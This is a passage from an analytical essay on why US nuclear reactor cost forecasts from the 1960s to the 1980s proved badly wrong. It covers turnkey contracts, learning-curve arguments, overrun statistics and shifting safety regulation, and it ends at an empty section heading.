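The new plants were also far larger than any that engineers had run. By late 1967 utilities had ordered units of nearly 1,100 megawatts, but the first big American reactor, the 436-megawatt plant at San Onofre, reached full power only that December. Analysts at the RAND Corporation had confirmed by 1962 that more technically ambitious projects tend to have bigger overruns. The magazine Resources noted at the time that the orders rested on "the calculated expectation, not the accomplished demonstration, of competitiveness".

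A utility that doubted the price could still have had good reasons to order a reactor. Montgomery and Quirk mention protection against rising coal prices and fewer problems with air pollution. By the end of the turnkey years, the cost of building coal plants was also rising by 15% or more a year. Montgomery and Quirk think utilities that chose nuclear power then may have been right in hindsight, even though they badly underestimated what their plants would cost. Devanney, in *Nuclear power not only can and should*, argues that nuclear power was as cheap as coal in the late 1960s.

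### Why buyers could not check the price

Through 1970, complete costs were available for only five American reactors larger than 500 megawatts, and economists did not publish a statistical analysis of reactor costs until 1974. Only General Electric and Westinghouse knew what the turnkey plants had cost them. Outsiders face a similar problem with AI services, whose prices need not cover their costs either.

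The first completed plants made the problem worse. Six of the seven new reactors that Montgomery and Quirk list for 1968 to 1970 were turnkey plants. Their owners reported what they had paid, and these figures went into the official statistics as construction costs. A utility that waited for completed plants before deciding would therefore have found an average of about $130 per kilowatt for those that opened in 1970. That was almost exactly the Oyster Creek price, and it too reflected the manufacturers' discount.

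The AEC could have commissioned a better estimate. Its first published study of construction costs, in 1968, put a 1,000-megawatt plant at about $135 per kilowatt. Montgomery and Quirk found that the study understated the materials, assumed no inflation and used an unrealistically low interest rate. The AEC's next estimate, in June 1969, was $250 per kilowatt.

In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp, who had worked for the AEC, and Jean-Claude Derian, who had worked for its French counterpart, described "a circular flow of mutually reinforcing assertion" about the economics of reactors. None of the plants ordered in the rush was operating at the beginning of 1970, they wrote, so nearly all the economic information about them came from expectations. Manufacturers cited each new buyer as proof that their product was sound. Officials cited the industry's analyses as proof that their research policy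 had worked, and the industry cited the officials in return. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the book at length in *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*.

Utilities also had little reason to look harder. State regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs plus a return on its investment. At an allowed return of 7%, a $70 million plant earns its owner $4.9 million a year. If the plant ends up costing $140 million and the regulator accepts the bill, the owner earns $9.8 million. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, calls this a "de facto insurance policy" for utilities that tried an experimental technology. A regulator could refuse a price increase, as Georgia's did in the early 1970s, but in 1966 a utility executive could reasonably expect customers to pay for most of an overrun.

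### The people who doubted it

The doubts began almost immediately. Coal executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that General Electric had sold Oyster Creek below cost. British and Russian engineers questioned the figures, and French officials tried unsuccessfully to get details from the company. American newspapers reported the foreign doubts but noted that these countries were competitors. The coal industry was right about the price, but it also had an interest in the matter, so a utility that discounted claims from interested parties would have discounted this one along with General Electric's.

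Philip Sporn was harder to dismiss, because he had been president of American Electric Power, a large utility. In 1964 he wrote an evaluation of nuclear power after Oyster Creek, which Congress published with comments from the AEC and the industry in *Nuclear Power Economics, Analysis and Comments, 1964*. He kept updating his figures. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*, written in early 1970, reports that he found the quoted construction cost of an 1,100-megawatt reactor had risen by 20% between 1967 and early 1969.

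Even so, most sceptics in the press underestimated the problem. Madrigal considers a *Washington Post* article of September 1964 the most sceptical of the period, but it put the error in General Electric's figures at no more than 12%.

### A deliberate loss or a mistake?

Many accounts treat the turnkey plants as loss leaders, sold below cost to attract customers, and there is good evidence for this. John McKitterick, a General Electric vice president, later told *Fortune* that his colleagues saw "a game of massive stakes" and feared ending up with nothing if they did not get utilities to build. In the annual report it issued in 1967, the company said that "earlier commitments made to win customer acceptance" of nuclear technology were still affecting earnings.

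But a planned loss probably explains only part of the gap. In one account that Montgomery and Quirk repeat, General Electric's engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but break even over three plants, as experience made the second and third cheaper. Under the learning formula, a learning rate of 20% means the second plant costs 80% as much as the first and the third about 70%, for an average of 83% across the three. The company could then have broken even by selling each plant for 17% less than the cost of the first. The estimated discount at Oyster Creek was 46%. To break even over three plants at that discount, the engineers would have had to expect a learning rate of about 60%.

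The timing also suggests that the manufacturers underestimated their costs. Westinghouse blamed its overruns mainly on labour costs, which rose by about 5% a year before 1967 and about 30% a year from then on. It also blamed lower productivity, licensing costs and the environmental movement. These problems became serious only after the companies had withdrawn their offers, and Montgomery and Quirk found no sign that the manufacturers foresaw them any better than the utilities did. Westinghouse had reason to blame outside events for its losses, so its account needs some discounting. But a General Electric executive had said that Oyster Creek would make "a slight profit" unless unforeseen difficulties arose, and the company went on to sign several more contracts on similar terms, which would have been an expensive way to advertise if its managers had known the true cost.

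Westinghouse's record suggests that competition made the losses larger. It sold San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee before the Oyster Creek announcement, at the higher price, and absorbed about a third of their combined cost. On the later plants, sold at or near General Electric's price, it absorbed 57%. The wage increases also raised the cost of the later plants more, but Westinghouse had probably based its price for them on General Electric's.

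Montgomery and Quirk explain the end of the guarantees more sympathetically. Utilities had feared that large reactors might not work, and the manufacturers were best placed to remove that fear by building some at their own risk. Once utilities believed in the technology, they could bear the risk of overruns more cheaply than the manufacturers, because they could pass costs on to customers. This would explain why utilities stopped insisting on a fixed price, but not why they expected to pay no more without one.

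Most likely, General Electric chose to accept a modest loss, Westinghouse matched its price, and both companies badly underestimated what the plants would cost. Because much of the loss was probably a mistake, the manufacturers' own files would have contained the same optimistic estimate until construction was well under way. If the whole loss had been deliberate, the true cost would have been in those files from the start, and a large customer such as the TVA might have insisted on seeing it.

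## American construction costs and the savings expected from experience

Utilities that ordered reactors after mid-1966 had no price guarantee, so they paid the full cost of their plants and recorded it in their accounts. Statisticians could finally use those accounts to compare the owners' cost forecasts with what they spent.

### The record of 75 reactors

Falk published the comparison in 2008, using federal data from 1986. It gives overnight costs, which exclude interest, per kilowatt of capacity in 2006 dollars, so general inflation and interest do not explain the gap between forecast and actual costs.

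| Construction began | Plants | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 169% |
| All | 75 | $938 | $2,959 | 207% |

The 207% in the last row is the average of the groups' overruns, weighted by the number of plants in each. Comparing the average actual cost with the average forecast gives an overrun of 215%, because expensive plants then count for more.

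The data come from *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), a study by the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's independent statistical agency. The agency left out turnkey plants, whose owners' accounts did not include the manufacturers' losses. It also left out all plants that would open after 1986 and all those that utilities had abandoned. Eight of the 75 plants were only about 90% complete, so the agency used their owners' latest estimates as the final costs.

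These choices probably make the record look better than it was. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, put spending on plants cancelled through 1984 at $25 billion. The cut-off date also removed the slowest projects from the last group, because a reactor begun in 1977 could enter the table only if its builders finished, or nearly finished, it within about nine years. The five reactors left in that group took 112 months on average, against 132 for the group before, and their smaller overrun is weak evidence that forecasting had improved. Falk reports overruns above 250% for the more than 40 projects still under way when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979.

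### Forecasts that followed costs upward

Utilities did learn that reactors were becoming more expensive. Their forecasts rose from $612 to $1,630 per kilowatt in ten years, and the last forecast would easily have covered the cost of a plant begun in 1966. But costs kept rising while each new plant was under construction, and utilities allowed only for increases that had already happened.

The plants begun in 1966 and 1967 took about seven and a half years to build, so they opened around 1974 on average, at a cost of $1,279. Utilities that broke ground in 1974 and 1975 expected to pay $1,263 but ended up paying $4,817. They had in effect forecast that the next reactor would cost what the latest ones had, though they may not have reasoned this way.

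Owners revised their estimates during construction, but the revised estimates were also too low. The Energy Information Administration collected the estimates at several stages. Its figures are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt, so they are lower than Falk's for the same plants.

| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Half complete | 90% complete | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $414 | $583 | $623 |
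| 1968–69 | $361 | $552 | $877 | $1,062 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $683 | $1,105 | $1,407 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $824 | $1,773 | $1,891 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $1,132 | $2,160 | $2,346 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $1,065 | $1,937 | $2,132 |

The owners of plants begun in 1974 and 1975 still expected less than half the final cost when the work was half complete. The plants begun in 1970 and 1971 cost 27% more than their owners had estimated when the work was 90% complete.

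To find out why, the agency used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Among finished plants, overnight cost was 1.2% higher for each 1% increase in construction time. Initial estimates did not reflect this. Owners forecast the same overnight cost for two otherwise identical plants even if one would take twice as long to build. Later estimates rose with the time a project had already taken, but never with the time its owner still expected it to need. Utilities were adding the cost of past delays and rule changes to their estimates while assuming there would be no more of either.

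The usual method of estimating encouraged this. An engineer first worked out the labour and materials for the plant, then added interest and price rises for the expected construction period. Under that method, a delay adds costs only through interest and price rises. In practice, a delay can also mean idle crews, layoffs and rehiring, and redoing finished work to meet new rules. The agency warned that its data could not separate these causes and that construction time was only a proxy for them, so faster construction would not by itself have saved money. It also accepted that utilities could not have foreseen some of the later events.

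Adjusted for inflation, total cost including interest rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. Three quarters of that increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land per kilowatt. Utilities often blamed inflation and interest rates, which did raise the bills that customers saw. But interest mattered less than it otherwise would have, because inflation exceeded borrowing costs in five of the years between 1971 and 1981.

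The Shoreham plant on Long Island is an extreme case. In 1967 its owner expected to spend $194 per kilowatt on a 540-megawatt reactor that would open in 1973. Ten years later, the magazine Rain reported that the owner was about to announce a new estimate of $1,416 per kilowatt, for a plant that had grown to 821 megawatts and was now due to open in 1980. Inflation explained some of the increase. But Rain also adjusted the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) October 1974 cost study, still the current official one, for Shoreham's size, region and opening date, and got only $662 per kilowatt.

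### Learning rates from other industries

The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright first described the learning curve for factory workers who repeated the same tasks on the same model of airplane in the same building.

O'Connor's master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Application of the Learning Curve Technique to Nuclear Power Production*, applied the idea to reactors, using data up to December 1967. A student's thesis can hardly have influenced any orders, but this one sets out every step of a common way of reasoning. O'Connor assumed that costs would fall with experience in the nuclear industry, as they did in many others. He measured experience by the total capacity that utilities had committed to, about 47,000 megawatts, though most of those plants were still being designed or built. When he plotted the cost of power against this total, the cost appeared to have fallen by 34.5% with each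 doubling of committed capacity in the early years and by 5% per doubling since.

Little of this decline came from learning in Wright's sense. The early drop began with Shippingport, a small first plant whose power cost about $60 per megawatt-hour. O'Connor attributed part of the decline to the larger size of later plants. Many of the later points were forecasts, so the curve fell partly because people expected costs to fall. The curve also included turnkey plants sold below cost. O'Connor noted that construction costs had generally exceeded the estimates, but he still expected "a greater decrease" in the near future.

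Experience saved labour where the work was repetitive. The engineering firm United Engineers found that crews building a second reactor on the same site often needed about 20% fewer hours for each unit of material. The mistake was to expect similar savings from one site to another, with different crews and contractors, while reactor designs were changing and growing about fivefold in size during the 1960s.

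Engineers expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt, and they were partly right. The Energy Information Administration estimated that making a plant 25% larger would cut its cost per kilowatt by 12% if it took no longer to build. But a plant of that size took 18% longer to build, and the extra time was associated with a 22% higher cost. Together, these effects made the larger plant about 7% more expensive per kilowatt. Owners' forecasts included the saving from size but not the cost of the longer construction.

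Learning from finished plants also takes time. By the time the plants begun in 1966 and 1967 were opening, utilities had started building 56 of the 75 reactors in Falk's table. In 1971, when few of the 75 can have been running, M. J. Whitman assured a United Nations conference in Geneva that experience would bring costs under control. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian wrote that this belief remained the conventional wisdom for the first half of the 1970s and became the basis for another surge of orders.

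Costs instead rose as the American industry gained experience. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports a learning rate of −115% across 107 American plants, meaning that the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of about 2.15 with each doubling of total capacity. Because an industry-wide average could hide savings within individual designs, the paper also examines the four standard reactor designs with more than eight gigawatts of capacity each. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same design still differed in other ways, which may explain part of the increase.

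The −115% figure summarizes the historical record well, but it is a poor estimate of how much building one reactor changed the cost of the next. Industry experience and safety regulation both grew steadily over the years, so the Energy Information Administration could not separate their effects. The economist Martin Zimmerman tried to do so in a 1982 study of 41 plants. He found that experience did reduce costs, with some of the savings staying with the builder and the rest spreading across the industry. The agency doubted his result because experience and regulation had grown together.

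Costs may also have depended on who managed the work. In the agency's data, utilities that managed their own construction built reactors for about 35% less than others, and their cost advantage grew as they gained experience. Outside contractors showed no such improvement. That finding rests on only two companies, Commonwealth Edison and Duke Power, and in a 1981 study Komanoff found that six plants designed and built by their owners had cost more than the rest of his sample.

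### Construction time and output

In 1960 the AEC expected a reactor to take 42 months to build. It raised this estimate to 48 months in 1967 and 60 months in 1974. Reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 took 78 months on average, 18 months longer than even the 1974 estimate.

Utilities were somewhat less optimistic. They forecast 52 months from the start of site work to commercial operation for plants begun in 1966–67, and 68 months for those begun in 1974–75. The actual times were 91 and 132 months. At 10% interest, lengthening construction from 68 to 132 months raises the interest accrued by opening from about 33% of the overnight cost to about 77%. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities had underestimated the combined cost of interest and price rises during construction by a factor of three to four.

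Forecasts of output were also too high. In 1972 Louis Roddis, the president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, said that most if not all of the studies that had persuaded utilities to build reactors assumed a capacity factor of 80% or more. Up to mid-1980, reactors of more than 800 megawatts averaged 54%. Official forecasts came down slowly, to 75% in 1974, about 70% in 1977 and 65% in 1982.

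This error multiplied the error in construction cost. A reactor that runs at 54% of capacity instead of 80% produces about a third less electricity, which raises its construction cost per megawatt-hour by 48%. If it also cost three times its forecast to build, its construction cost per megawatt-hour is about 4.4 times what the owner had planned.

American reactors did eventually exceed the forecast capacity factor of 80%, and they now average about 93%. Experience probably helped more in running plants than in building them, because operators do much the same work on the same machine for decades. Running a reactor is therefore more like working in Wright's aircraft factory than building a reactor on a new site is.

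### The first independent studies

Bupp and colleagues at Harvard and MIT published the first statistical study of reactor costs in 1974. They found that nuclear plant construction costs rose two to three times as fast as coal plant construction costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

Mooz (1978), a RAND Corporation researcher, ran a regression on 39 reactors in *Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants*, which the Department of Energy had commissioned. Other things equal, plants cost $141 more per kilowatt, in 1976 dollars, for each year later that their construction permits were issued. Firms that had designed more plants had lower costs, but Mooz found no sign that the industry as a whole was learning. A year later, in RAND's *A Second Cost Analysis of Light Water Reactor Power Plants*, he repeated the analysis with better data on 55 reactors and found that the increase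 had continued.

Komanoff's 1981 study covered 46 reactors completed between 1972 and 1978. His regression separated the experience of the firm designing a plant from that of the American industry as a whole. Costs fell by 7% when the firm had built twice as many plants before, but rose by 49% when the industry's total capacity doubled. If both doubled together, costs rose by about 39%. Komanoff thought the increase came from safety rules that multiplied as the industry grew, but his data cannot prove this because many other things changed over the same years.

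Komanoff also used his results to forecast the ratio of nuclear to coal construction costs. According to him, a nuclear plant could cost 20% to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still break even, because its fuel is cheaper. The ratio had been just over 1 at the start of the 1970s and passed 1.5 by the end of the decade. He predicted 1.75 to 2.65 for plants finished in the mid- to late 1980s. By 1985, the ratio for that decade's plants was between 2.0 and 2.5. The construction company Bechtel had predicted 1.25 after the Three Mile Island accident, and the Department of Energy's 1980 estimates implied no more than 1.5.

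Komanoff was an energy consultant who worked for opponents of nuclear projects, and he himself compiled the figures that vindicated him. His nuclear figures, at least, have good independent support. He put the cost of reactors due for completion after 1982 at $2,250 per kilowatt in 1984 dollars. The Energy Information Administration later arrived at $2,346 in 1982 dollars for plants begun in 1974 and 1975, many of which opened after 1982. The agency had asked Komanoff to review a draft of its report.

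### Why outsiders did the work

The government and the industry had more data than any of these researchers but used a different method. United Engineers prepared the government's estimates by designing a plant on paper, pricing its labour and materials, and adding 10% to 15% for surprises. This works when designs are stable. But in the 1970s the real cost of new reactors was rising by about 14% a year, so a margin meant for a whole project covered roughly one year of increases.

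One of the firm's managers, J. H. Crowley, understood the problem. In 1976 he told New York's utility regulators that "the regulatory climate is still dynamic" and that current estimates reflected only the rules in force at the end of 1975. According to Komanoff, United Engineers' reports to the government contained no such explicit warning. Komanoff also wrote in 1985 that the Department of Energy had never compared its past forecasts with the results. In 1986 the department's statistical agency compared the utilities' forecasts with the utilities' actual results.

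The industry's own surveys were worse. For 1977 and 1978 the Atomic Industrial Forum, the trade group, reported that nuclear plants produced cheaper electricity than coal plants, but the owners of 12 of the 14 most expensive reactors had not supplied their figures. Lewis Perl, an economist at a firm that advised utilities, did run regressions. In a talk in April 1978 he used only completed plants, and all three of his formulas projected steep cost increases. A second version added the utilities' own estimates for unfinished plants, which flattened the trend. Komanoff says that Perl used only this second version from late 1978. Perl, whose clients had an interest in defending their reactors, thus repeated O'Connor's mistake of basing a cost forecast on other people's forecasts.

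The cost trend was also hard to see because utilities reported a single total for each plant, which combined interest with spending in the dollars of many different years. State regulators allowed different ways of calculating that interest, and the reported costs of two identical plants could differ by as much as $2 billion. Anyone who wanted to see the trend first had to separate the parts of these totals, and utilities had little reason to pay for work that their opponents could use against them.

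### Where the extra money went

A regression can show that costs rose with time or size, but not what the builders spent the money on. To find out, Eash-Gates and colleagues used a government database that broke the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts, from the reactor to the temporary buildings on site. They calculated each account's share of the plant's total cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

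The basic reactor design stayed the same throughout, and 72% of the increase came from indirect costs. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineers in the home office, supervisors on site, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Their large share fits the earlier finding that slow projects had higher overnight costs, since a site needs supervisors and offices for as long as it stays open. United Engineers compiled the database, whose figures describe a model plant rather than a real one. The figures start in 1976, by which time utilities had begun nearly all of the 75 reactors in Falk's table, so they provide little evidence about the increases of the early 1970s.

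To look at productivity and design, the researchers built a more detailed model of the containment, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive gas from escaping. In simplified form, the direct cost of each part is

cost = volume × (price of material + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour of labour)

Lower productivity was the main reason that the direct cost of the containment rose between 1976 and 1987. The containment's dimensions did not change, but workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour, so each cubic metre of concrete took twice as much labour. Productivity fell in American construction generally, but five to six times as fast at nuclear sites. According to interviews from around 1980, skilled workers on reactor projects were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for materials or tools, working in overcrowded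 spaces or getting in the way of other crews.

Design mattered more after 1987. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor, the type at the Vogtle site in Georgia, can cool itself after an accident with less help from operators. Its designers had to separate the steel shell from the concrete around it and make the steel five times as thick. The thicker steel accounted for 70% of the increase in the containment's direct cost between 1987 and 2017, and that period accounted for 80% of the increase since 1976. On those figures, one design change explains more than half of the increase since 1976. But the researchers attribute only about 30% of the increase to research and design, and about 70% to changes on site, including direct interference by safety inspectors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different periods.

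The direct cost of the containment was only 3% to 4% of the cost of the whole plant in 1976 and 1987, so its history may not be typical. But productivity fell short of expectations in more than one period. Crews at Vogtle and at the abandoned V.C. Summer project in South Carolina installed concrete at an eighth to a thirteenth of the rate in the industry's estimating guidelines. The same guidelines include an assumed 6% cost reduction for each doubling of capacity after the first eight gigawatts of a new design.

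## Safety rules that changed during construction

Companies that built reactors blamed many of their overruns on the government, which kept tightening safety rules during construction. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued regulatory guides describing acceptable ways to design and build a reactor. The number of guides grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, doubling about every two and a half years, according to figures in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a study by the think tank IFP. People still disagree about how much this contributed to the missed forecasts and whether forecasters should have expected the rules to tighten.

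### Why more reactors led to stricter rules

Part of the reason is arithmetic:

expected accidents per year = number of reactors × chance of an accident per reactor per year

A regulator who wants to hold the total risk of a serious accident steady must tighten the rules as the industry grows, even if nobody discovers a new fault. If each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a country with ten reactors can expect one accident a century, and a country with 200 can expect one every five years. To get back to one a century, every reactor would have to become 20 times safer. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* lists the size of the industry and its closeness to cities among the reasons for concern about reactor safety.

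Reactors were also getting bigger. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after operators shut the plant down, and it can melt if cooling water doesn't reach it. In small plants, engineers expected the containment to hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. By the late 1960s, the AEC's safety staff and advisers doubted that containment would hold it in a 1,000-megawatt plant, so safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale. A LessWrong review of *Safe Enough?*, a history of nuclear safety, compares the jump in size to aircraft makers going straight from First World War planes to 100-seat airliners.

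The early designs also left out some hazards. According to IFP, designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Later studies showed that severe earthquakes were possible in far more places than anyone had assumed. Regulators wrote rules about tornadoes only after a company applied to build in an area with many tornadoes.

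### From emergency cooling to Three Mile Island

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers working for the AEC in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small mock-up of a reactor. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The mock-up was not an accurate model of a power reactor, but the result cast doubt on the AEC's calculations. The agency, which was still promoting reactors as well as regulating them, tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly by publishing interim standards in June 1971. Opponents challenged the standards, and public hearings ran from January 1972 into 1973. Some of the AEC's own experts testified that they had doubts. The agency adopted stricter standards at the end of 1973. By then, utilities had started building 56 of the 75 reactors in Falk's record.

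In July 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to make its own full environmental review of every nuclear plant, including those already under construction, where it had to consider changes before the builders finished. The case involved the Calvert Cliffs plant, which a Baltimore utility was building on Chesapeake Bay. A new law required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, and the court found that the AEC had interpreted it too narrowly. The AEC did not appeal, and licensing slowed sharply while it rewrote its procedures. The case concerned matters such as the warm water that plants discharge, so a forecaster who followed only the debate about accidents would have missed it.

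Congress split up the AEC in 1974, and the NRC took over licensing in January 1975 with no duty to promote nuclear power. Two months later a fire burned electrical cables at Browns Ferry, the Alabama plant that the Tennessee Valley Authority had ordered in 1966. Builders of later plants had to separate main and backup equipment with barriers and more distance, so that one fire could not disable both. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* cites Browns Ferry as a sign that experience justified at least some of the rules.

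On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. The NRC says its handling of the crisis led to a major review of its practices, followed by stricter safety measures and oversight. IFP estimates that the required changes raised a new plant's labour costs by about 10% and its materials costs by about 15%. If no other cost rose faster, a new plant became at most about 15% more expensive, far less than the average overrun of about 200%.

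The rule changes probably affected unfinished plants more than finished ones. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Nathan Hultman found that the shortest construction time stayed at around five years for plants begun between 1966 and 1972, then rose substantially for those begun in 1973 and 1974. They suggest that these later plants were just far enough along in 1979 and 1980 for changes to be difficult, though they do not consider the data conclusive.

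### What a new rule did to a half-built plant

IFP uses the example of a pipe that must pass through a beam to explain why builders try never to change a design during construction. If engineers know about the pipe in advance, they can design the beam with a hole in it. If the beam is already in place, workers have to cut or reinforce it on site. If it can't take a hole, engineers have to redesign the piping, which affects other work in progress. Other crews may then have to stop, and a nuclear site could have 5,000 workers.

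Paperwork added to the delay. When two parts got in each other's way at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, workers had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing. On an ordinary site, they would have moved one of the parts themselves. There were thousands of such changes. Because the scope of the work kept changing, utilities often paid contractors their costs plus a fee, which gave contractors less reason to economise.

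Rework took up less than a quarter of the time that crews lost. Workers at reactor sites lost 5.75 hours a week to rework and 19 hours to shortages, overcrowding and waiting, according to a 1980 study. New rules also disrupted delivery schedules, so they probably caused some of the waiting, but a better-run site would have lost less time under the same rules.

A delay also leaves more time for the rules to change again. If each year of construction brings changes that take a fraction d of a year to carry out, then

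actual time = planned time ÷ (1 − d)

If d is 0.5, a five-year job takes ten years, because builders complete six months of the original work each year. If d is 0.6, it takes twelve and a half years. Utilities expected the plants they began in 1974 and 1975 to take 68 months, but they took 132, which corresponds to a d of about 0.48. That overstates the effect of regulation, since some utilities slowed their projects when demand for electricity weakened. But it illustrates how a steady flow of moderate changes could double the length of a project.

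### Estimates that assumed fixed rules

The official cost estimates left out this process. Komanoff points out that United Engineers priced paper designs for the government that met an assumed set of safety and environmental requirements. The government's computer model could vary the location, the type of cooling tower and the layout of the turbine, but it had no setting for unstable rules or changing designs. In 1977 the Department of Energy used the model to estimate that reactors completed in 1986 would cost $1.1 billion per 1,000 megawatts. After allowing for unexpected inflation and interest rates, Komanoff found that plants due between 1985 and 1987 were costing twice that.

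This method gives the cost of a plant under the current rules. Engineers could have calculated that cost perfectly and still produced a bad forecast, because the rules would change before the plant was finished. A larger allowance for surprises would have helped only if they had based it on how fast the rules were changing.

The department's comparison with coal had a similar flaw. For most of the 1970s, its analysts assumed that pollution controls would raise the cost of coal plants about as much as safety rules raised the cost of reactors. In 1980, after Three Mile Island, they doubled their estimates for both, although the previous estimates already included any new rules for coal plants. A utility that relied on these figures would have concluded that stricter regulation was no reason to prefer coal.

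### Would costs have kept falling?

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, makes the boldest claim about what the industry lost. He took cost data for 349 reactors in seven countries from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) and plotted overnight cost against the total capacity that the world had started building. For six of the countries, he fitted one line to the years when costs were falling and another to the years when they were rising. American costs began rising in 1967, when the world total had reached 32 gigawatts. He then extended the falling-cost lines to 2015.

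| Country | Learning rate before the break | Learning rate after | 2015 cost per kilowatt if the early rate had continued | Actual 2015 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% | $349 | $3,881 |
| Canada | 27% | −23% | $614 | about $4,000 |
| France | 34% | −28% | $257 | $4,797 |
| Germany | 28% | −82% | $334 | about $5,000 |
| Japan | 35% | −56% | $485 | $3,676 |
| India | 7% | −54% | $739 | about $2,000 |
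| South Korea | (started later) | 33% | – | – |

The costs are in 2010 dollars. For the seven countries combined, the learning rate fell from 24% to −23%, and Lang concludes that reactors could now cost about a tenth of what they do.

His paper does not investigate why the break happened, though he thinks the likely root cause was public concern about safety, heightened by the protest movement, and the political and regulatory response to it. Others blame the regulators directly. Devanney argues that the NRC tries to prevent releases of radiation whatever the economic and social harm. In March 1979, for example, it shut down several plants because their pipe supports might have failed in an earthquake as large as any on record. He estimates that the shutdown cost the public at least $350 million. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites Devanney's figures for the cost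 of nuclear electricity, which are $70 to $120 per megawatt-hour in practice and $30 to $40 under better regulation. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* rejects the rival explanation that costs rose because every utility wanted a different reactor.

Lang's counterfactual combines two claims that need separate support. His figures imply that the American trend line stood at about $980 per kilowatt at the break. If costs had stayed there, a reactor in 2015 would have cost a quarter of the actual price. To get from $980 to $349, costs would also have had to fall by 23% with each of the next four doublings. A reader can accept that regulation made reactors much more expensive and still doubt that costs would otherwise have fallen by nearly two thirds.

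The early slope is the weakest part of the argument. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the data Lang reused include misleading figures for early experimental and demonstration reactors. Those plants were small and very expensive per kilowatt, so including them makes the early decline steeper. Much of that decline came from building larger plants, and manufacturers could not keep making reactors ten times larger. Koomey and colleagues also object that overnight costs leave out interest, but this matters less here because including interest would make the later, slower projects look even more expensive and sharpen the break.

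The turnkey contracts also make the break in Lang's American cost data harder to interpret, because General Electric and Westinghouse stopped offering them in mid-1966, just before the break. If the data record what the owners paid, recorded costs were lowest while the manufacturers were absorbing nearly half the bill, and started rising when buyers had to pay all of it.

Lang's chart begins at an eighth of a gigawatt, eight doublings before the break. At 23% per doubling, the cost falls by a factor of eight over that span. If the true cost at the break was twice what the trend line shows, the cost fell only by a factor of four, which is a learning rate of 16%. Extending that slower trend to 2015 gives about $980 per kilowatt instead of $349. This correction is rough, and the real one would probably be smaller, because only the last plants before the break were turnkey.

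Anticipating doubts about his projection, Lang argues in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* that there is no apparent physical or technical reason why the early rates could not have lasted. He points to American airlines, whose costs fell by 27% with each doubling of traffic between 1960 and 2013 while deaths per passenger-mile fell about a thousandfold. This is good evidence that an industry can become both safer and cheaper. But regulators approve an aircraft design once, and the manufacturer then builds hundreds of copies in a factory. South Korea's nuclear industry is a closer comparison, though IFP notes that the utility reported its own costs without an independent audit and that some experts doubt them.

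### What Three Mile Island cannot explain

Koomey and Hultman mainly dispute the popular belief that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ruined the industry. About 40% of American reactor cancellations came before that year, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Costs were already rising fast, and plants that opened around 1974 had cost about twice as much as forecast. Other countries, including Britain and Germany, also had rising costs and delays without a comparable accident.

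Lang agrees that the trouble began long before the accident, and dates the break to 1967. He dates each plant by the start of its construction, so plants begun in 1968 were still being built when the cooling standards and the Calvert Cliffs ruling arrived in the early 1970s. The timing is therefore consistent with regulation as a major cause, and also with the end of the turnkey discount.

Koomey and Hultman give several other causes, including high interest rates and slower growth in demand. They also blame the industry for building larger plants before it had enough experience with earlier ones. Some companies started construction with as little as 10% of the design complete, so they would have had to make many changes on site even if the safety rules had stayed the same.

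### How much of the increase came from regulation

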